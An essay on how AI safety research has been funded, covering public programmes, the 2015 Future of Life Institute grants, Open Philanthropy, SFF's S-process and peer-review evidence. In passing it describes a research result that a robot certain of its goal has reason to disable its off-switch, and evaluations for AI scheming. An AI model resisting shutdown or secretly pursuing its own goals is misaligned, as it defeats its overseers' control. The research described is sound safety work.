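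Critics have also objected to how closely some donors and recipients were connected. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, attacks the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. One of its examples is the FTX Future Fund, which the philosopher William MacAskill advised. The fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. Neither sum was specifically for AI safety research. The connections do not show that the grants were bad, but members of the public who disliked the arrangement had no vote on it.

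Reich's discovery argument gives AI safety donors a better defence, since they took up an uncertain subject with a long time horizon. He also thinks foundations may legitimately develop policies that citizens and officials later approve. By that standard, a donor may start a field without asking the public, but the public should eventually get to judge the results and decide whether to adopt them.

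Even then, a donor may influence the decision. CSPO's *Can Philanthropy Save Public Science?* asks when private help strengthens a government and when it becomes "private steering of public institutions". The question applies to NSF's 2023 programme on the safety of learning systems because Open Philanthropy co-funded it.

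## The case that governments were already funding safety research under other names

Some researchers doubt that AI safety was as neglected as its donors believed. When Open Philanthropy began its programme in 2016, government agencies were already paying computer scientists and engineers to make AI systems more reliable and easier to check. Few of these people called their work AI safety. If that work helps keep advanced systems under control, donors supplemented public funding rather than substituting for it.

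### What the agencies paid for

DARPA started three programmes of this kind in the late 2010s. Explainable AI funded research on ways to show users why a system had reached a decision. Assured Autonomy funded work on ways to establish that vehicles and other machines that learn will operate safely. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) funded defences against inputs designed to fool a system, such as an image altered so that software misreads it. NSF funded university research on safe autonomy and on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.

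NSF had not published a breakdown of this spending, so the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, made its own in *Trust Issues*. The group's analysts searched the awards of NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and sorted a random sample of 100 abstracts from each year by purpose. Between 10 and 15 percent of the AI money went mainly to what the government calls trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety received about 6 percent, while interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs) and fairness received about 2 percent each. Privacy's share grew from under 1 percent to about 5 or 6 percent.

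NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. If the directorate's proportions hold for the whole agency, about $48 million a year went to robustness and safety, and $80–120 million to trustworthy AI as a whole. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide in 2019. NSF may therefore have spent as much on robustness and safety as these donors spent on all their AI safety work.

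The NSF figures are rough because six percent of a sample this small is only a handful of grants a year, and the analysts had only titles and abstracts. Most of the money also went through general computer science competitions. FAS estimates that programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, including one on safe learning systems that NSF opened in 2023, total only about $20 million a year. The overall share did not rise between 2018 and 2022, although the government's 2016 and 2019 AI research plans both made trustworthiness a goal.

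### Leech's estimate

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to measure how much academics outside the AI safety community were contributing. Leech was writing for effective altruists, who had often read that fewer than 100 people in the world worked on the problem. Some of the totals they relied on deliberately left out related work. Seb Farquhar's 2018 figure of $9.09 million, for example, excluded people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons.

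Leech compared two groups. The first, which he called "EA safety" after effective altruism, included FHI, MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of this work took place at universities, and he counted it only in this group to avoid counting it twice. One of his headcounts for the group was about 110 researchers, taken from a review of work published in 2019. The second group was everyone else in academic computer science who worked on AI, between 84,000 and 103,000 people.

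Most of those academics do nothing relevant to controlling advanced AI. To estimate the share who do, Leech used this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the safety-relevant share of academic AI research. C is the share of research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims at short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, such as making a system less easily confused by noise, which makes it both safer and more useful. SL is the part of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of systems far more advanced than today's.

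Leech multiplied the number of academics by SR and then cut the result by 80 percent, because he assumed people working on a neighbouring problem would contribute less than people working on the problem itself. He concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as EA safety's. He was highly confident that it was notable but had little confidence in his particular numbers.

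A simple version of the calculation shows why he thought so. According to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2 percent of AI research concerned safety, defined broadly enough to include fairness and transparency. If S is 2 percent and any help from capabilities research is ignored, 1,680 to 2,060 academics would be working on short-term safety. After the 80 percent cut, they would be equivalent to 336 to 412 dedicated researchers if all their work carried over to advanced systems. To match EA safety's 110 researchers, 27 to 33 percent of that work would have to carry over. This only illustrates the size of the numbers, because the Observatory counted papers and Leech counted people.

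### How far the discount moves the answer

Leech meant his 80 percent discount to be harsh. Vojta Kovařík, commenting on the post, was unsure how much less useful research is when its author doesn't have catastrophic risk in mind. He thought the loss might be only 10 percent, but 98 percent would not have surprised him much. The table uses Leech's range for the number of AI academics and his figure of 110 researchers.

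| Discount on academic work | What 1,000 relevant academics are worth | Share of AI academics needed to equal 110 dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 researchers | 0.12–0.15% |
| 80% | 200 researchers | 0.53–0.65% |
| 98% | 20 researchers | 5.3–6.5% |

With Leech's discount, academia matches EA safety if about one AI academic in 150 to 190 does relevant work, which is easy to believe. With a 98 percent discount, one in 15 to 19 would have to do so, a far larger share than is consistent with the Observatory's figure.

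Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought the true discount was well above 80 percent. In a comment on Leech's post, he guessed that EA safety did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. If 1 percent of AI academics were doing relevant research, that would imply a discount of about 95 percent. Shlegeris still saw a roughly 30 percent chance that Leech was about right on the relative contributions. Both men had a stake in the comparison, and Leech disclosed his.

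The discount also matters less than SL, which multiplies both halves of the formula. If short-term safety research is irrelevant to advanced systems, the academic contribution is zero. Leech acknowledged this and relied on what he called the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will help with much more advanced ones.

Leech also counted people by where they worked, not by who paid them. If governments paid for only half of the relevant academic work, roughly the federal share of research at American universities and nonprofits, the percentages in the last column would double. But the EA safety count of 110 included teams paid by DeepMind and OpenAI, so it overstates the number of researchers philanthropists supported. These errors partly offset each other, but the estimate is better evidence of a large academic contribution than of a large public one.

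As a check, Leech looked for mainstream research that had proved useful to AI safety and found examples such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Shlegeris pointed out that the list had nine items from two decades, while Leech himself rated two pieces of EA safety work from 2019 as more significant than any of them. Leech replied that he had listed only what he happened to know. He later wrote of his post, "Overall I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

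### Whether it was the same problem

The main objection to this view is that publicly funded researchers were working on a different problem. Many AI safety researchers worry about a highly capable system that works as built but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Making a system robust stops it from failing when its inputs are unusual, but does not correct its goal. A system with a bad goal could be more dangerous if it is also reliable.

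Formal verification is similarly limited because somebody has to write the specification first. One commenter on Leech's post observed that nobody knows how to specify "doesn't manipulate us", or even "recognizing kittens", in the formal language a proof requires. He thought these methods might become useful once other researchers had worked out what to prove.

Another commenter, who helped bring AI models into hospital radiology, made a similar complaint about research on explainable AI, estimating that more than 90 percent of it had very little value for understanding how models work inside. Most of it produced explanations after the fact to increase users' trust, and often nobody tested whether trust went up or should have. Leech had counted transparency as the clearest case of overlap, because 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI in a recent survey depended on it. Both may be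 right, since those proposals need a kind of transparency that most explanation research did not attempt.

Ben Garfinkel's example of a cleaning robot, which Leech quotes, is a good reply to the general objection. A robot trained only to minimise dust might throw out valuable objects because they are dusty, or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Anyone who wants to sell such a robot has to find a better way of giving it goals, which is also what AI safety researchers are trying to do. Their problem is therefore not confined to systems that nobody has built yet. But the example supports a role for companies at least as much as one for governments.

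Research can also help people it was not intended for. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a passage quoted under Leech's post, distinguishes direct effort on a problem from indirect effort by people working on something else. Few funders pay for research aimed at ageing itself, yet 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against it has probably come from general biomedical research. A sceptical commenter replied that universities employ a huge number of people who study animals, and nobody concludes from this that animal welfare gets enough attention. Which comparison fits AI safety depends on how much of the work has to be done by people who are specifically trying to solve that problem.

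The case also depends on whether one kind of research can replace another. Generous funding for robustness makes up for neglect of goals if making systems robust and giving them the right goals are two routes to the same result. Another commenter argued that both are necessary, in which case no amount of public money for robustness would be enough. A large total for all safety-related spending can therefore hide the fact that an essential part received nothing.

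### What counts as AI safety

The dispute is partly about what counts as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three definitions in use. Under the Safety Conception, a research project counts if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and works to reduce hazards in engineered systems such as aircraft and power stations. Under this definition, a project counts if it uses that discipline's methods.

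Who paid for AI safety depends on how it is defined. The Safety Conception includes most of the public work on robustness, privacy and fairness, along with nearly everything the donors funded. By that definition, governments were major funders before Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the area. The Catastrophic Conception excludes most of the public programmes, which makes donors the main funders outside the AI companies. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, used a definition of this kind, excluding bias and the safety of self-driving cars, and counted only 277 full-time technical researchers worldwide.

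DARPA's work on assurance fits the Engineering Conception well. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this conception excludes theoretical arguments about why advanced systems might seek power, attempts to estimate the size of the risk, and many proposals for regulation. Donors paid for much of that work at FHI and elsewhere, so on this definition some of their money went to research outside the field.

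Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception partly because it explains what work as different as philosophy and anomaly detection has in common. They also expect it to reduce harm, because how people draw a field's boundaries affects which research they fund and which experts governments consult. They note that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but talk and act as though bias and privacy were outside the field.

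Their argument may be a good reason to use the broad definition, but adopting it would not show that public agencies were funding every part of the field. Medicine is well funded, yet a particular disease can still be neglected. The gap-filling claim is therefore false for AI safety in the broad sense and much more plausible in the narrow sense. The claim is more useful when it specifies the research in question, because whether it is true then no longer depends on how AI safety is defined.

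Public funders were already supporting robustness research when donors arrived, and may have been spending more. The same is true of research on explanation in general, though the public share was small and little of the work may have been the kind that alignment researchers needed. For research on advanced systems that pursue unintended goals, the evidence suggests that donors were filling a gap in public funding. In 2014, Russell and Dietterich did not expect agencies to take up this research soon, and the public programmes of the following years had other aims. In 2023, FAS was still urging NSF to focus on making large models such as GPT-4 more reliable. Some academics surely worked on the problem with general public grants, but Leech's headcount and the NSF sample cannot show how many.

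## The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants and what would have happened without them

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit run mostly by volunteers, held the first open grant competition for AI safety research. The competition awarded private money using the procedures of a science agency, and most of the winners were university researchers who could also have applied to public funders. If they would have done the same research with public money, the donors added much less research than they funded.

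### From a conference to a call for proposals

In January 2015 FLI brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks about the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, paid for the meeting. FLI also published a list of research questions and an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,600 people signed the letter that year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The signers included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk had attended the meeting and soon promised $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as agreeing with "all these leading AI researchers" that safety was important.

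The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for proposals on 22 January 2015 and planned to give away about $6 million of Elon Musk's money in the first round. Its *Grants RFP Overview* invited proposals in computer science, law, ethics, economics and education, and excluded research meant only to make AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its existing abilities. FLI wanted its money to "complement, not supplement, conventional funding", and told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for NSF or DARPA. FLI was claiming that its grants would fill a gap, but it made this claim before anyone had applied.

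Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. They did not need academic credentials. Expert reviewers, mostly professors, invited about a quarter of them to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. FLI announced them on 1 July.

The process took just over five months, whereas NSF's can take nine or more. But GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes problems caused by FLI's haste. Some applicants were unsure which topics were eligible, or whether they should negotiate with their universities over FLI's 15 percent limit on overheads. On the reviewers' advice, FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Twelve of the 37 winning grants were below that amount, three of them by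 $1,600 or less. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the two stages, possibly in part because of the pressure on budgets. That pressure may also partly explain why the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the later progress in AI.

### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Almost 300 applicants asked for about $105 million in total. Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell was then helping to set up, had followed the competition closely because it was the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Howie Lempel, read the first-stage proposals with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded.

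Musk's terms made the shortage worse, because FLI had to spend his $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. If it funded a one-year project with this money, the same amount would go unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money came without this restriction, and Lempel also helped restructure the budgets of several projects so they could run longer.

Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, enough for FLI to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. GiveWell explains that the aim was partly to pay for the extra research and partly to make the competition succeed, since able researchers who tried a new subject and were rejected might not have tried again.

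### What the donors paid for

FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, an average of about $190,000 each. About 12 percent of applicants won a grant, which is about half NSF's success rate in fiscal 2021, but most of FLI's rejected applicants had written only a short summary. About half of the 75 or so teams invited to write a full proposal won a grant.

The average is also misleading because one grant was much larger than the rest. The awards in the Future of Life Institute's list add up to $6.7 million, of which $1.5 million went to one research centre. The other 36 averaged about $145,000, and the median of all 37 was $125,000. Many provided around $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy said it would expect one graduate student to cost.

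The centre, led by Nick Bostrom, was a joint Oxford and Cambridge project on policy for advanced AI. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the award as £1 million for FHI and CSER. That was more than FHI's 2014 budget, so it was a large addition even when split between two institutes over three years.

Stuart Russell won the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how machines could learn what people want by watching them. Thomas Dietterich received $200,000 to develop methods for detecting situations a system's designers had not anticipated, so that the system could then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Heather Roff, at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons should require.

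AI Impacts, a small project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do, received a grant of $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) explains that this and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The grant ended an urgent need for money at AI Impacts, though it would have been a minor addition for a professor with a large laboratory.

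### Which projects needed the grants

If Open Philanthropy had given nothing, the competition would still have gone ahead on Musk's $6 million. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 comes to $148,000 for each of the eight, close to the average grant excluding the centre, so the estimate is plausible. Without that money, the panel might still have funded some of the eight by cutting other grants. After a year, six of the eight were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

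Without Musk there would have been no competition, and the winners would have had to find money elsewhere. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some would have succeeded, but doubted that most would.

| Number of grants | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
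| 6 | Policy and strategy projects, at least some of which were somewhat likely to have happened anyway |
| 8 | Recipients in effective altruism who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| 2 | A rationality training centre and its summer programme, both of which it later funded directly |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants. The staff had not studied the projects in depth and said they had little confidence in several of these judgments. Much of the assessment came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition while he was a researcher at FHI. FHI shared the largest grant. FLI's staff reviewed the assessment before publication. Dewey and FLI's staff had reasons to think the competition had been worthwhile, so the doubts in the assessment about up to 14 of the grants are more persuasive than the praise for the others.

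A project that would have happened without FLI's grant might still have needed another private donor. This is especially likely for the recipients in effective altruism, few of whom had an obvious public funder. In those cases the grant replaced other philanthropy and had little effect on what the government paid for.

The university researchers are more likely to have had public alternatives. They received 25 of the 32 project grants, and several were leaders of their profession. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Manuela Veloso, another winner, had also led it. Researchers of this standing usually compete well for agency grants. Every full proposal had to list the senior researchers' current and pending grants, so FLI knew what other funding the winners had, but neither of Open Philanthropy's assessments compares these grants.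 Francesca Rossi, who led the main international AI conference organisation and knew the other funding programmes well, said FLI's programme filled "a gap in the overall scenario of international funding programs", though she had just received $275,000 from it.

### What followed from the grants

By the spring of 2017, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants and 87 workshops that the winners had organised or attended. Russell's project is the best documented. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* that Russell's group developed a mathematical model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot play a game. The robot tries to achieve the person's goal but does not know what it is, so it must learn it from what the person does. Earlier methods assumed that the person simply acts as well as possible towards the goal. Russell's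 group proved that this is not always the best behaviour when the two are working together.

They also used the model to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal while off. If it is uncertain, it does better to let the person switch it off, because that decision is evidence that its plan was bad.

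Russell's group began in these papers to build the technical framework that he had expected agencies to wait for, so the grant may have led agencies to fund such research sooner, even if they would eventually have paid for the same work. But Russell was drawing attention to AI risk before the competition and would probably have continued without it. The grant probably had more effect on how soon he had results and how many students joined him. In the spring of 2016 he taught a graduate course on the subject to about 20 doctoral students and 5 undergraduates, who continued to meet every week. That summer Open Philanthropy agreed to give Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years for a research centre under his direction.

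Other winners also kept ties to the field. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan used his FLI grant to study risks to the financial system and later received money from Open Philanthropy to work on measuring and forecasting risks from AI. Percy Liang, a Stanford machine learning researcher, had won $255,160, and one of his students was in Open Philanthropy's first class of AI fellows in 2018. AI Impacts was still active in 2017, when it published its estimates of the field's early funding. Because the people involved remained in AI safety, these cases are easier to find than those of winners who finished their projects and returned to other subjects.

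### New research or a new label

A researcher can also win a safety grant by describing existing work in new terms. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called this "fishing for money". *An International Request for Proposals* warned that FLI would reject such proposals and would not renew any it funded by mistake. Open Philanthropy nonetheless wrote in 2017 that it had become more concerned about projects that claimed to address safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway.

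Many cases are hard to classify. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to extend a program he had developed for proving that computer-controlled machines behave safely. Engineers had already used it to check a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Platzer proposed to adapt the method to systems that rely more heavily on AI, which could count either as new safety research or as a continuation of his existing research. FLI's rules allowed work on near-term problems if it was likely to help with more advanced systems, so continuing earlier research did not necessarily break them.

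The small size of the grants made relabelling more likely. A professor with $60,000 a year could pay for part of a student's time but could hardly change the direction of a research group. Counting papers does not help to distinguish relabelling from a change of direction, because researchers can produce papers either way. For example, one of the three papers listed for Russell's project is about simplifying a general planning method, and its connection with safety is less obvious than that of the other two.

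Even grants that caused little new research may have made AI safety more respectable. An expert panel had judged it worth funding, well-known professors had accepted the money, and almost 300 teams had considered what they could contribute. FLI's activities also influenced at least one public funder. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals.

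However, Musk gave his money because prominent researchers had already signed the letter, so the subject would have gained some respectability without him. The competition gave researchers a reason to do more than sign. Open Philanthropy thought it had probably contributed little to these wider effects, since the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

### How to measure the effect

A better test would compare the applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it. FLI's procedure called for the panel to rank the full proposals, so its records should show who was in each group. The two groups were probably similar in ability and interest before the awards, so any large difference between them later would be mostly due to the grants.

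For each applicant, the study would record earlier papers, other grants at the time, and papers, students and funding over the next five to ten years. If rejected applicants did much the same research with money from public agencies, the donors had mainly changed who paid for it. If they dropped the subject, the grants had probably caused research that would not otherwise have happened. Experts who did not know who had won grants would also judge how much each applicant's later papers differed from the earlier ones, to detect existing work relabelled as AI safety.

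The sample would be small. Suppose the study compared eight teams on each side of the funding line and found that six winners and three losers were still working on AI safety five years later. If the grants had made no difference and the same nine teams would have stayed anyway, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the winners' favour about 16 percent of the time.

The result would also apply only to proposals near the funding cutoff, not to those the panel would have funded anyway. Rejected applicants had seen the open letter and spent weeks writing a proposal about AI safety. If the competition itself drew them into the field, comparing them with the winners would hide that effect. Measuring it would require comparing both groups with AI researchers who had similar records but never applied.

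## Who decides: donors' staff and advisers compared with peer review

The Future of Life Institute let outside experts choose the winners of its 2015 competition. The donors who paid for most of the field's later growth usually relied on staff or advisers instead. Open Philanthropy used its own staff, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, uses a group of advisers that changes from round to round. An NSF programme officer also has a good deal of discretion, but must normally obtain outside reviews before using it.

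### Staff who investigate and approve

At Open Philanthropy, one staff member investigated each potential grant. The investigator got to know the applicant and the plan, then recommended an amount to the people with authority to approve it, who in 2016 were Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. Investigators could also help revise a plan, as Howie Lempel did with several budgets in the 2015 competition.

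The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since made this process faster. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), staff have shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved one recent grant 12 days after the first conversation. It gave Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, an initial $10 million to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

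NSF, by comparison, aims to answer applicants within six months. If the Tsimerman grant followed the typical procedure, two people committed more money in 12 days than the whole 2015 competition distributed. They could act while the opportunity was new, but they had little time to discover a mistake and needed few colleagues to agree.

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says the programme moves quickly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. Staff time is the programme's main limit, and shorter investigations let each person handle more grants.

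### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". SFF (2023) describes a round with six advisers, called recommenders. For every application, each adviser states a marginal value function, which shows how much they value the next dollar to that applicant at each level of funding. An algorithm then gives the advisers turns, and on each turn it assigns some money to the applicant for whom that adviser values the next dollar most. The advisers discuss the results, change their numbers if they wish, and rerun the calculation until their last meeting.

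In an invented example, two advisers, Ana and Ben, have $600,000 to distribute among three applicants, with $100,000 assigned each turn.

| Applicant | Value to Ana of the first, second and third $100,000 | Value to Ben of the first, second and third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Training course | 9, 7, 5 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Theory group | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 6 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she values at 10. Ben gives his first $100,000 to the theory group, which he also values at 10. Ana values a second $100,000 for the laboratory at only 8, so she next funds the training course, which she values at 9. Ben funds the theory group again, at a value of 8. On their last turns, Ana funds the laboratory again and Ben funds the theory group again, because he values its third $100,000 at 6 and everything else at 4. The laboratory ends up with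 $200,000, the course with $100,000 and the theory group with $300,000.

Suppose the algorithm averaged the two advisers' values instead. The six highest averages would be 8, 6.5 and 5 for the laboratory, 7 and 5.5 for the course, and 5 for the theory group, so the laboratory would get $300,000, the course $200,000 and the theory group only $100,000. If both advisers had to support every grant, the theory group would get nothing. SFF chose its method to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

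Ana also can't gain influence by multiplying all her numbers by ten, because the algorithm compares them only with one another. But applicants may be able to gain by asking for more. In an early version of the software, the value of each additional dollar to an applicant fell by default in a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last. If an adviser thought a group could use $200,000, the 200,000th dollar was worth almost nothing. If the group persuaded the adviser that it could use $400,000, that dollar was worth half as much as the first. An adviser in a $9.6 million round warned that this rewarded large requests, though the developers planned to allow other curves.

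### What the funder still decides

The funder chooses how much to rely on each adviser. If Tallinn gave Ana four turns and Ben two, each of the three applicants would get $200,000. He can also adjust the final amounts or make grants that did not come out of the process. In the 2023 round, the recommendation calculated from the advisers' numbers was $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided to give it $1 million.

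His choice of advisers matters too. In 2024, SFF divided them into three tracks, with six on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with the concentration of power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with using AI to help disadvantaged people (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025, SFF had expected the three Freedom advisers to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six Main advisers' $14.97 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

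Some grants depended almost entirely on one track. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organisation, got $1,002,000 from the Freedom advisers and $12,000 from the Main advisers. SFF also runs a simulated adviser that averages everyone's values, and it assigned the organisation nothing. The other advisers may have valued the work but seen better uses for their own share once the Freedom advisers had provided $1 million.

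In a small field, the advisers often know the applicants or are applicants themselves. Peer review has a similar difficulty. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both Main Track advisers in 2025, when the round recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI. The Freedom advisers recommended $1,561,000 of that. Under the rules of an earlier round, advisers could not fund an organisation in which they had a declared conflict of interest, but they could answer colleagues' questions about it.

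Another group decides which applications the advisers consider. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who win a "speculation grant", an early payment approved by individuals whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. In past rounds, more than 95 percent of the applications that advisers evaluated had one. Most organisations receive this money within a month of approval, but the full round takes six to eight months, so SFF's main process is no faster than NSF's.

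### Lending a budget to individuals

Some donors delegate further through regranting, which means giving individuals a budget and letting them choose the grants. Manifund, a nonprofit, has run such a programme for AI safety since 2023. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. By its own assessment, many of its best regrantors made grants alongside jobs at AI companies. Its main argument for regranting is that a person's first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each regrantor knows of a few opportunities that nobody else has noticed.

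Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research organisation that started in 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. On this basis, Manifund values its early stake at $7.6 million, more than it has spent on regranting altogether. But Manifund was writing to raise money and had picked the example after seeing the outcome. The valuation also depends on another donor's opinion of the organisation, not on what the research achieved.

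### How well reviewers predict results

NIH provides unusually good evidence on whether peer review works, because its reviewers score each proposal. NIH then funds proposals in order of score until the year's money runs out (Boston University, *Does Peer Review Really Work?*). *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed.

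Li and Agha adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers and grants, institution, career stage and degrees, because reviewers might have given better scores to famous scientists who would have done well anyway. After the adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse still went with 15 percent fewer citations. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, a grant with a score ten points worse was 19 percent less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14 percent less likely to produce a patent.

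A later reanalysis of 102,740 of these grants was much less favorable to peer review. It covered proposals ranked in the top 20 percent, because NIH had recently been funding only about the top 10 percent. Among these, a proposal's ranking explained only about 1 percent of the variation in grant productivity.

The two findings are compatible. With so many grants, even a weak relationship is easy to detect. The reanalysis implies a correlation of about 0.09 between ranking and productivity. If both followed a bell curve, the better-ranked of two proposals would turn out more productive about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Reviewers therefore seem to recognise better research on average but can't reliably rank proposals that are all good. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they don't show whether reviewers were right about the proposals they rejected.

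This evidence does not show that AI safety's donors do better. Peer reviewers would probably do worse in a field this new, but so might a donor's staff. Nobody seems to have tested the donors' predictions in the same way. Someone could start with SFF's published tables and check in a few years whether projects with one enthusiastic backer did better than projects that appealed to the average adviser.

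### What a more patient funder achieved

People often cite the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit, as an example of a private funder outdoing a public one. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* describes HHMI as funding "people, not projects", judging the quality of a scientist's work as a whole, encouraging risk, allowing for failure and committing support for seven years or more.

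In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared HHMI investigators with NIH grantees who had similarly strong records. The HHMI group were 73 life scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, whose work the economists followed until 2006 (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2009). The economists gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices. They then compared how each group's output changed over time, so that a lasting difference in ability would not distort the result.

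The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and shifts in their research suggested they were exploring new questions. *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress* quotes the economists as calling the effects "quite large". They contrasted HHMI's patience and detailed feedback with NIH's short grants, fixed deliverables and harsh renewal decisions. However, statistical weighting can correct only for differences the economists could measure, and HHMI may have been good at spotting scientists whose best work was about to appear.

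The study is also weak evidence for letting a donor's staff choose whom to fund. HHMI differed from NIH both in how it picked scientists and in how much freedom it gave them afterwards, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Like Weaver, HHMI chose scientists who had already proved themselves, which AI safety's donors could rarely do. If the freedom explains the result, a public agency could offer the same terms and keep peer review.

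Donors to AI safety offer some of this freedom. Nearly every grant in SFF's tables is for "general support", which an organisation can spend as it thinks best. But even very large grants are shorter than HHMI's. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. SFF's grantees have to apply again in each round, usually to different advisers, with no guarantee of another grant. A researcher who fears a gap in funding may avoid the slow, uncertain projects that HHMI's investigators could attempt.

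### Whether donors shaped the field's topics

Funders influence research by choosing among proposals. By one count on an online forum, evaluations and benchmarking made up 68 percent of the technical AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy recorded for 2024. Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave, and benchmarks are standard tests for comparing systems. The remaining 32 percent covered everything else, including work on why a system behaves as it does and how to give it better goals.

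This shows that Open Philanthropy's grants were concentrated, but not that it changed what researchers wanted to do. Researchers may have proposed more evaluations because they now had powerful systems to test and AI companies were willing to use the tests. Apollo Research, for example, developed evaluations for scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. The count covers only one year and the grants on record, so a few large grants could change the percentage considerably. A breakdown of the rejected proposals would be more informative.

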